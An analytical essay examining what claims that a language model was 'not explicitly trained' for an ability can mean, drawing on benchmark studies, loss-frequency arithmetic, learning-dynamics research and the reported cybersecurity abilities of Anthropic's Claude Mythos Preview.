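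The most telling result is that the newer models' advantage depended on the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, researchers usually score a model by checking which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Older and newer models did about equally well on these. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored 11 to 12 points higher than the older ones on the same questions. Conversely, the gap on MMLU nearly vanished when they dropped the multiple-choice format. The newer models were better at multiple choice but did not know more than the older ones.

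This is good evidence that examples in the right format matter, and it also shows that a test can understate what a model knows if the model has had no such examples. An older model that scored no better than chance on MMLU had learned many of the answers from ordinary prose. After 64,000 practice questions, models needed about 23 times less pretraining computation to begin scoring above chance, so an ability that had seemed to require a large model appeared in much smaller ones.

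Developers have since matched training text to tests more systematically. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and, by default, keeps the top tenth of the text. A model trained this way may not have seen any of the test questions, but it would be strange to say that the benchmark's tasks were not part of its training.

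Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the idea to reasoning models. They compared a pretrained mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several versions that other teams had trained further to reason. These versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models the same practice by reinforcement learning, first on one problem with its answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without answers, where a model was rewarded for matching its own most frequent answer. The gap largely disappeared, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead.

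Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. They may be right, but the practice they gave the base model is itself a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training that produced some of the versions they compared. The base model may have caught up because it had received similar training. The experiment does make it plausible that the base model could already find many of the answers, since rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer gives it no new answers. This bears on the question that OpenAI's loss figures left open for o1, although a small model trained heavily on mathematics may be a poor guide to o1.

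### Common and rare versions of a task

If examples in the training text matter, a model should do better on a common task than on an equally simple rare one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived this prediction from the way developers train language models and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They also predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the question is. The scores are out of date, but the design is still the clearest of its kind.

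Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 possible shifts, and one procedure decodes them all, but three are much more common on the web than the rest: 1, the simplest illustration; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and under 3% with each of the remaining shifts.

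Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. Nor can trouble with letters, since both models could spell almost perfectly. Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested the same idea with addition in unusual number bases, such as base nine, where 45 + 36 is 82. According to McCoy and colleagues, that study also found that models did reliably worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks.

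The probability of the answer mattered too. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, it was right 51% of the time if the hidden sentence was an ordinary one and 13% if it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) · P(answer)

The last term affects the answer when a model is unsure of its decoding. A perfect decoder would ignore it, because only one sentence fits the coded message. Suppose the model's reading of the letters favours the correct sentence by ten to one, but some wrong sentence is a thousand times more common in text. The wrong sentence is then favoured by a hundred to one. Errors often fit this pattern, as when GPT-4 was given a message, coded with a shift of 12, about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning, and produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

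McCoy and colleagues claimed that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. A year later they repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that most of the difference between common and rare tasks had disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, whereas o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. Some difference remained, as o1 wrote much longer chains of thought for the rare acronyms and did worse at reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with the same letter. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most.

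Models have improved further since then. GPT-4 also made mistakes when counting letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test had only five items, too few to show whether common cases are still easier than rare ones, but the results do show that the 2023 scores aren't limits on what models can do.

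These results support the data-level view for GPT-4. Its training text almost certainly contained the component skills for a shift of 2 and many worked examples with a shift of 3, yet the model could hardly do a shift of 2. So for GPT-4, examples of a similar task did not count as training on this one.

The o1 results are harder to classify, because OpenAI has not published the model's training data. Its later training may have included many rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms, and by Rogers and Luccioni's rule we should assume it included these or similar examples until someone shows otherwise. But that training may instead have taught the model to work through any procedure step by step. In that case, examples too different from the task to help GPT-4 were similar enough to help o1, and searching a model's training text would not be enough to tell whether it was trained for an ability.

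## The view that the developers' intentions decide

On the designer-intent view, whether developers trained a model for an ability depends only on what they were trying to do. They usually know this, even when searching the training text can't settle the question. Google trained PaLM to translate only if people at Google meant the training to produce a translator, regardless of what the text contained or what lowered the loss.

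Ordinary usage supports this view. Someone who carries pianos up stairs for a living may become good at weightlifting, but few people would say that the removal firm trained them for it. The job rewarded strength, as the loss rewards translation, and gave them plenty of practice at lifting, but nobody intended to produce a weightlifter. The word "explicitly" also suits a statement about purpose better than one about the contents of a dataset.

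### Two early statements about GPT-3

Two papers from 2021 used such wording about GPT-3, and both make most sense as statements about what OpenAI set out to do.

Bommasani and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report, that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for few-shot learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) or anticipated that it would have this ability. Rogers and Luccioni cite this description for their Definition 3.1.

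OpenAI gave GPT-3 no separate training in few-shot learning, but the claim that nobody anticipated the ability is doubtful. Radford and colleagues had already prompted GPT-2 with pairs of English and French sentences to make it translate, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 presents the model as a test of whether this kind of learning improves with size. If OpenAI built a larger model partly in the hope that it would learn better from prompts, the company was arguably even aiming for the ability.

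The other statement is from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex. Early tests had shown that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description. The researchers found this exciting because GPT-3 "was not explicitly trained for code generation". They probably meant that nobody at OpenAI had set out to train GPT-3 to write programs. They can hardly have meant that GPT-3 had never seen code, since the web is full of programming tutorials.

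Codex's developers did set out to make a model that writes code. They trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. On 164 new programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, while the largest Codex model solved 28.8% at the first attempt. The objective-level view doesn't distinguish the two models, because writing code lowered the loss for both. The data-level view can distinguish them, since Codex had far more code to learn from, but its developers gave it that code because they wanted a model that could program.

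### Four things a developer might mean

The GPT-3 cases show that "not explicitly trained" can express at least four different claims about the developers. Different evidence would refute each one.

| What the developers may mean | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| They did not aim at the ability | A plan or target for improving it |
| They did not foresee it | A forecast of it from before the training |
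| They did not know that the data contained it | A record that they had found such material or put it there |
| They built no dedicated training for it | Training tasks, or text chosen for the purpose, that exercise it |

The designer-intent sense, as defined at the start, concerns what developers aimed for. The other facts often accompany a lack of aim, but they can also occur when developers did aim for an ability. GPT-3's developers arguably aimed for few-shot learning without training the model specifically for it. Conversely, a developer could add thousands of chess games to improve a model's reasoning without caring whether it played chess. Google knew that PaLM's data contained Bengali but seems not to have known about the translations. Foresight also comes in degrees, which forecasting contests can measure, whereas a company either built a set of training tasks or did not.

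### Anthropic's statement about Claude Mythos

The distinction between these meanings became important in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in widely used software and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic had tested the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser with some of its defences removed, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the test. Anthropic gave access to only a small group of organisations, largely because of these abilities.

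Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They described the capabilities as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The post comes from Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

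On the plainest reading, Anthropic designed no training specifically for these abilities. The explanation about general improvements also implies that Anthropic was not trying to produce them.

The post concludes that improvement in writing exploits "should be no surprise", because the work is mostly combining well-understood techniques. A month earlier, in an account of its work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Anthropic had predicted that models' ability to exploit flaws would soon catch up with their ability to find them. That forecast was less bold than it looks, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. But the general direction was clear even without that early access. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was a step up over earlier models in a field where performance was already rising rapidly.

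Carlini and colleagues also don't claim that the training data lacked relevant material. They mention in a footnote that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs, which it presumably knew from training, when they asked it to exploit some known flaws in the Linux operating system. They therefore preferred to test it on flaws that nobody had yet reported, which could not have been in the data. In the earlier addition example, this is like knowing that the model never saw 345 + 678 but not knowing how many other sums it saw. The training data could have included a great many other flaws, described in decades of published security reports.

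Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report it published with the model, describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The section on this data gives no figure for material about security and no list of the tasks the model practised in later training. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research, but withholds the details as too sensitive to publish. These passages do not contradict the red team's statement, but they give an outsider very little with which to check it.

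Retellings have made the claim stronger. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model "on security-related tasks". That would rule out training the model to repair insecure code, for example, but the original wording does not rule this out.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six months before Mythos Preview, describes the security skills of the company's earlier models as by-products of building generally useful assistants. It then says that Anthropic assigned researchers to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, while deliberately avoiding work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If any of that training carried over to Mythos Preview, then Anthropic did train it to find flaws, and the April statement is true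 only of exploiting them. Such a case also shows that a company need not have a single intention, since a small team may have been aiming at an ability that colleagues working on the rest of the model regarded as a side effect.

### Whether to believe it

Some outsiders doubted that general improvement could explain the results. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspected that Anthropic had trained the model directly on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning. Security work suits that method very well, because a program can check whether an attack succeeded and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic already had test environments from its safety evaluations, which it could have converted for training. The gains were also very large in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. In Beren's experience, a large jump in one ability usually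 comes from training aimed at it, while pretraining a bigger model brings broader and more modest gains.

Beren calls this speculation, has no inside information and does not discuss the red team's denial. The lopsided gains are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a general improvement can produce them. If an exploit takes ten steps and fails when any step goes wrong, raising the model's success on each step from 60% to 90% raises its success on the whole exploit from 0.6% to 35%. A test that scored the steps one at a time would show only the rise from 60% to 90%.

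Later models offer a rough test, because Anthropic's aims changed. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cybersecurity abilities in particular. In July 2026 it described Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and according to Quartz (2026), it had withheld such training on purpose. This is a stronger claim than the one about Mythos Preview, because a developer who deliberately withholds a kind of training has at least thought about what would count as that training.

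Opus 5 improved at security anyway. Quartz reports that it found flaws 79.4% of the time in one of Anthropic's tests, against 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that general improvement can produce the ability to find flaws. But Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them, succeeding on 4 challenges compared with 13.

Better programming alone does not seem to explain that gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents the model as the new leader on some tests of coding and knowledge work, but still behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Mythos 5 may have had security training that Opus 5 did not, or Anthropic may have limited Opus 5's cybersecurity abilities, as it tried to do with Opus 4.7. The models may also differ in other ways that matter for long attacks. The comparison makes Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview more believable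 for finding flaws than for exploiting them, but it cannot show how Anthropic trained that earlier model.

OpenAI said it had trained its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The designer-intent view therefore distinguishes between real models. By their developers' accounts, GPT-5.3-Codex was trained to find flaws and Opus 5 was not, even though both had the same basic objective and were presumably trained on a good deal of text about software security.

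### An expensive way to learn what is on the web

Rogers and Luccioni object to calling an ability emergent merely because its developers were unaware of it, and they give chess as an example. ChatGPT could produce moves that looked plausible but were often illegal, as one would expect from a model trained on the web's many records of chess games. If this surprised OpenAI, that was because of what OpenAI expected, and it doesn't make the ability emergent.

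The objection is strong against anyone who treats a developer's surprise as evidence about how a model works. On that view, an ability would stop being emergent once the developers read their data more carefully. PaLM's translation of Bengali would have stopped counting as emergent when Briakou and colleagues found the sentence pairs, although nothing in PaLM had changed.

But people also need to know about unplanned abilities to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a complete inventory of the web would not tell them what the model can do. GPT-4's training text very likely explained how shift ciphers work, yet GPT-4 could not decode a shift of 2. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were probably trained on much the same public writing about security, but Opus 4.6 nearly always failed to exploit the Firefox flaws and Mythos Preview often succeeded. Training and testing the models revealed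 what they could do with the web's contents, and not only what those contents were.

An explainer on emergent abilities from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for caution because developers usually test for abilities only after training and cannot predict an ability they never thought to measure. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, there may be no time to prepare for it. The explainer's example, written well before Mythos Preview, is a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical software flaws. Anthropic says it restricted access to Mythos Preview because it saw a large jump in these abilities during testing.

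This reply is about foresight. An attack is just as harmful whether or not the developer wanted a model that could carry it out. If the developer didn't intend an ability, that matters to an assessor mainly as a warning that there may be no good tests for it, because developers tend to measure what they are trying to improve. In the Mythos case, Anthropic did have tests, because it had tracked its models' security skills for several years. An ability that nobody intended or thought to look for is more worrying.

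### Counting what the developers knew

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a more careful way of taking developers into account. He distinguished two kinds of generalisation, which is the ability to handle new situations. "System-centric" generalisation requires only that the situation be new to the system, while "developer-aware" generalisation requires that it also be new to the system's developers.

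A traditional chess program judges positions by rules its programmers wrote. It can choose a good move in a position that is new to it, but much of the credit belongs to the programmers, who understood such positions in advance. Chollet's standard counts the developers' knowledge as part of what the system started with. The evaluation puzzles in his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are therefore meant to be unknown to the developers of the systems being tested.

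This version avoids the objection about discovering the web, because the developers' ignorance is not enough for a result to count. PaLM was trained on the sentence pairs that Google had overlooked, so its Bengali translations don't show developer-aware generalisation. By contrast, when Mythos Preview finds a flaw that nobody has reported, the flaw is new to both the model and Anthropic.

It is harder to decide whether the task is also new. The flaws were new, but the general types of flaw and the techniques for exploiting them were not new to the model or its developers. Chollet's standard therefore requires judging how different a situation must be to count as new, and the data-level view had the same difficulty with similar examples. The standard also requires knowing both what the developers had in mind and what was in the data, so it is harder to apply to a commercial model than either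 test alone.

### If nobody designs any of it

Another remark by CSET, taken literally, would make every claim of this kind trivial. Programmers specify only a network's simple structure and the algorithm that trains it. They don't write in the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" needs an object, although models learn both. CSET concludes that every ability a neural network acquires is emergent. Bommasani and colleagues come close to this usage when they describe emergent behaviour as implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed.

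The remark is right about how developers make these models, and it helps explain why they have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. But it can't be what Anthropic meant about Mythos Preview, because it would also apply to an ability that Anthropic had built thousands of training tasks to teach. It would make the security skills of GPT-5.3-Codex emergent too, although OpenAI trained for them on purpose.

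The designer-intent view depends on distinguishing aims from mechanisms. OpenAI could decide to make GPT-5.3-Codex better at finding vulnerabilities, and choose its training accordingly, without deciding the value of any of the network's weights.

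## How strongly the loss rewards a rare ability

Suppose that an ability helps a model predict only one token in ten million. The ability lowers the loss, so the model was trained for it in the objective-level sense. But few people would ordinarily say that a model was trained for something that made so little difference to its loss. Whether the reduction in loss means much for a rare ability depends on how large it is and on whether training responds to reductions of that size.

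### Frequency times gain

The amount by which an ability lowers the average loss is a product:

reduction in average loss = f · g

Here f is the fraction of tokens that the ability makes easier to predict, and g is the average reduction in loss on those tokens. A reduction of 1 nat means the ability multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7. If g is 1 nat and f is one in ten million, the average loss over all tokens falls by 0.0000001 nats. OpenAI published its models' losses to three decimal places, and this drop is ten thousand times smaller than the smallest difference those figures can show.

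Ten trillion tokens of training text contain a million tokens that call for the ability, so the ability saves a million nats in total, or about 180 kilobytes of compressed text. The average saving per token looks negligible because almost all of the text has nothing to do with the ability. Adding more text of the same kind increases the total saving but doesn't change the average.

A compressor has to store the program only once, so the total matters. An ideal compressor would include the ability if the extra program took up less than 180 kilobytes, which is plenty of room for a program such as a converter between the Gregorian and Islamic calendars.

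The numbers are similar for PaLM's Bengali. If each of the 43,046 translated sentences had 20 English tokens, those tokens made up about one in every 900,000 training tokens. Raising the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the average loss by about 0.0000018 nats and the total loss by about 1.4 million nats.

### Why gradient descent is not an ideal compressor

At each step, the training software follows the gradient averaged over a batch of text, rather than searching for the shortest program. In a batch of ten million tokens, the rare ability would matter to about one, and the software would average that token's gradient with those of the other 9,999,999. A run on ten trillion tokens would have a million such steps. Small updates in the same direction can add up over that many steps, but they may not be enough for the model to learn the ability.

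Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately oversimplified model. Each kind of token has its own weight w, which should be zero, and its own frequency π. With a step size of α, plain gradient descent leaves

w(t) = (1 − απ)ᵗ · w(0)

after t steps. Let α be 1. For a token with a frequency of one in a hundred, the error practically vanishes within a thousand steps. For one with a frequency of one in ten million, about 90% of the error is still there after a million steps. Developers can't simply take larger steps, because the weights for the commonest tokens would become unstable.

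Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradient for each weight by its recent size, which in the simplified model makes the speed of learning independent of frequency. Kunstner and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. So rarity is less of an obstacle than the formula suggests. But the simplified model gives every kind of token its own weight, whereas in a real network common and rare text mostly share the same weights, so rescaling can't completely separate their effects.

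A compressor can also evaluate an ability once it is complete, while gradient descent follows only changes that reduce the loss immediately. If half of an ability doesn't reduce the loss, gradient descent may not move towards the other half, however many nats the whole ability would save.

Finally, a network has limited capacity, so it may not learn an ability worth 180 kilobytes if other things are worth more. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed educational web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Memorising the biographies would have lowered the loss on them, but a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none until they made up more than about 30% of the mixture.

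Accuracy stayed near zero even when the team trained the model for longer, on 512 billion tokens. The biographies made up 20% of the mixture, and each one appeared about 3,000 times during training. Each biography accounted for about one token in 1.6 million in that mixture, which is fairly close to the frequency of the rare ability in the example.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as a knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. In the terms above, an ability that takes up c units of the network's capacity is worth learning only if f · g / c exceeds the reduction in loss per unit that the same capacity would give elsewhere. This explains why the threshold was sharp and why it was lower for larger models, which had capacity left after learning the patterns in the web text that reduced the loss more. It also explains why removing some of the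 biographies made the model remember more of them in total, since each remaining one came up more often.

The same kind of threshold appeared when the test was repeated with a small piece of mathematics, calculating the slope of a line through two points, which is arguably a better stand-in for an ability than a list of invented birthdays. The experiments used much larger shares of the text than one in ten million, and much smaller models than those in commercial use, so they don't show where the threshold lies for a current model. They do show that a model can fail to learn something after thousands of examples, even when learning it would lower the loss.

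### What a nearly perfect loss guarantees

The argument in the GPT-2 paper covers a model with the lowest possible loss. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) proved a theorem for models whose loss is only close to the lowest possible. The theorem is about text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable.

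It assumes that the task is "natural", which means that a person who knew the true probabilities of the next word could solve it with a weighted sum of them. For film reviews, one could give ":)" a weight of +1 and ":(" a weight of −1 and check whether the sum is positive. B is the largest weight allowed, and τ is the classification loss that remains with the best weights. The theorem also assumes that the texts in the task occur in the training distribution. If they make up a fixed fraction of it, that fraction is γ. (More generally, γ is the largest number for which every text is at least γ times as frequent in training as in the task.)

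If the model's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, then some weighted sum of the model's own probabilities solves the task with a classification loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far apart two sets of probabilities can be when the divergence between them is small. Dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which all of the model's excess loss falls on the texts that matter for the task.

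The table uses the most favourable values, τ = 0 and B = 1, and measures classification loss with the hinge loss. A classifier that always outputs 0, favouring neither class, has a hinge loss of 1, so a guarantee above 1 is useless.

| Task's share of the training text (γ) | Guaranteed classification loss if ε is 0.01 nats | ε needed to guarantee a classification loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.14 | 0.005 |
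| One tenth | 0.45 | 0.0005 |
| One thousandth | 4.5 | 0.000005 |
| One ten-millionth | 447 | 0.0000000005 |

A loss within 0.01 nats of the minimum would be extraordinarily hard to reach, and it still wouldn't guarantee anything about a model's performance on a task that made up a thousandth of the text. A better proof wouldn't solve this problem, because an otherwise perfect model that lacked the ability in the example would be within 0.0000001 nats of the best possible loss.

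But the theorem describes the worst case, and real models may do much better. Saunshi and colleagues point out that if a model's errors are spread evenly over all kinds of text, they hurt a rare task no more than a common one. Their assumption about natural tasks also holds up fairly well for film reviews. A simple classifier using a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for at most 30 chosen words labelled 82.6% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.5% for one using the network's full internal representation. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors to be evenly spread, though, and they were uneven for Gu and colleagues' biographies.

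### Skills learned in order

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), supposes that prediction depends on a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which it calls quanta. It also supposes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most useful ones first. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, the model learns them in order of how often they apply, so rare ones come last.

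The account also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum applying to a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to n^−α. This matches the smooth curves researchers see when they plot loss against model size, even though a model learns each quantum all at once.

Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open models. With that value, about 280,000 quanta would come before an ability with a frequency of one in ten million, yet quanta rarer than that ability would account for about a third of all the loss that training could remove. Learning one rare ability therefore lowers the average loss by almost nothing, but learning many of them lowers it a great deal, so a developer who keeps lowering the loss must eventually train a model that has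 some of them. The exact numbers mean little, because this calculation extends a power law well beyond the range where anyone has measured it.

When a model learns a rare ability depends on whether examples or training steps are the limit. If learning an ability takes a fixed number of examples, a million occurrences in ten trillion tokens may be enough. But suppose the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the ability's frequency. If an ability with a frequency of one in a thousand takes 1,000 steps, the rare one, with a frequency of one in ten million, takes 10 million steps, which is more than most runs have. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that this second rule makes sense only for plain gradient descent, where the size of the gradient is proportional to frequency.

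Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to predict whether three particular bits out of a hundred contained an odd number of 1s, and it had to learn which three mattered. Knowing only two of them doesn't help. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly.

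The results for language were less tidy, with the Pythia models improving on most tokens at several sizes instead of one. The researchers attributed this to those tokens depending on several quanta. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also worried that some of the sharp drops in loss might be noise, because they had only one run at each size.

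Later work has answered part of that worry. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. It fell at about the same time when a run was repeated with a different random seed, so noise can't explain the drop. The loss on rarer tokens tended to fall later. Giving more weight to text whose tokens were about to be learned made the loss on held-out text fall 11% faster. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) similarly found sudden improvements on groups of related examples that weren't visible in the average loss.

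A drop in the loss on one token is not the same thing as gaining an ability, so these results support the picture of ordered steps more firmly than the claim that the steps are skills. There is also good reason to doubt that frequency alone sets the order. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, revise the rule so that the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to

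κ / p

where p is its frequency and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. A network asked for the eighth power of a number, for instance, may find it much easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times. On artificial tasks of equal difficulty, frequency predicted the order well, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and the time of learning. When some tasks built on others, the order depended on both factors.

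The revision matters a lot for rare abilities, because the 280,000th place in the queue is right only if the ability is about as hard as everything ahead of it. Translating Bengali is rare in web text, but a network that already reads Bengali and writes English has most of what translation requires, so κ may be small enough to make up for a small p. An equally rare ability that shares nothing with common ones, such as a lookup table for an obsolete telegraph code, would be learned only after those ahead of it in the queue.

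### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Rare abilities contribute little to the average loss, while common strings contribute much of it. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) broke down a Pythia model's loss by vocabulary entry in *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of text. The model predicted common strings better than rare ones, but the common ones occur so often that 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss.

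A model may need a rare ability to predict an ordinary word, such as the "not" in "the proof does not work", so we can't conclude that half of the loss is unrelated to rare abilities. But the finding does mean that two models can have the same average loss while one is slightly better at common text and the other at something much rarer. In a preliminary check, Magnusson and colleagues also report that lower loss on some kinds of text went with worse scores on certain tasks.

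Their results include an extreme example of what an average can hide. One model, trained only on a filtered web collection called C4, had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from one source and 391,171 on scientific papers from another. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these correspond to losses of 2.6 and 12.9 nats. Giving equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would have produced a loss of about 10.8, so the model did worse than uniform guessing on the second set. Those papers contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and C4's filters had probably removed nearly all text of that kind.

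*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* shows that models with the same loss can differ in their abilities, even when those abilities are not rare. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on an artificial language whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. The models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations for two tasks, called A and B, which involved identifying parts of a sentence's hidden grammatical structure.

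| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and practically the same loss, but the ordinary one was about seven points better on both tasks. The third row shows how well the classifier did with only the true probabilities and no trained network. These probabilities have the lowest possible loss, but they gave the worst results. Liu and colleagues conclude that Saunshi and colleagues' account, which depends only on the probabilities, can't fully explain why language models are useful. Accuracy also kept rising when they continued training after the loss had stopped falling.

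Their explanation is that many settings of the weights give the same loss, and that training drifts towards "flat" ones, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter networks did better on the tasks. The size of the reward can't explain such a difference, because both networks get the same reward.

How far this applies to large language models is uncertain. Liu and colleagues could observe the effect because their models had almost reached the minimum loss, which no model of real text has done. Their tests also measured how easily a classifier could extract information from a network, not whether a model performs a task when prompted. Still, the results show that the loss alone does not determine what a model is good for.

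### The last sliver of loss

A low average loss would be least informative if models learned the abilities people care about last. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this possibility in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). Nostalgebraist accepts that a model which captured every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, from writing a textbook on advanced geometry to imitating a debate between leading economists, but asks the reader to suppose that most of these abilities lie in the "very last tiny sliver of loss" above the entropy of text. This sliver could be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from sampling noise. Lowering the loss would eventually produce the abilities, but perhaps only after an absurd amount of further training.

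This was a hypothetical, meant to show that one can accept the objective-level argument and still expect little from larger models. The logic is right, and the calculation at the start of this section shows how it could happen, but the extreme version has been a poor description of what followed. OpenAI's later models have a loss about 0.15 nats lower than GPT-4's on the company's own code, so GPT-4 was at least that far above the minimum for that text, and it could already do a great deal.

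In the same post, nost also argued the other way. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1, so nost inferred that models would improve most where they were worst and become passable at everything before they became excellent at anything. The argument is fair for g, the gain per token, which is often largest for abilities a model lacks entirely. But the loss multiplies g by f, and in Gu and colleagues' experiments small models remained very bad at the biographies while they continued to improve on ordinary web text. Later, nost added a note that early results from a large collection of tests had shown some abilities appearing suddenly with scale, and no longer fully endorses the post.

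Whether today's models are near the last sliver depends on the entropy of text, which nobody knows. A model's loss gives only an upper limit on it. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports losses of 0.55 and 0.54 bits per byte for two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, on excerpts from a varied collection of text called the Pile. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly 1.5 to 1.9 nats per token. Badger and Neligeorge consider it computationally infeasible at present to use ordinary next-token models to determine how much of this loss is entropy.

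The limit also depends on how much earlier text a predictor can use. In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and thought that the benefit of more context levelled off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) repeated the exercise with four language models. On web text, bits per character were still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, but on poetry they seemed to level off.

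So there may still be a good deal of loss left to remove. Even 0.01 nats per token would be enough to reward 100,000 separate abilities as rare as the one in the example.

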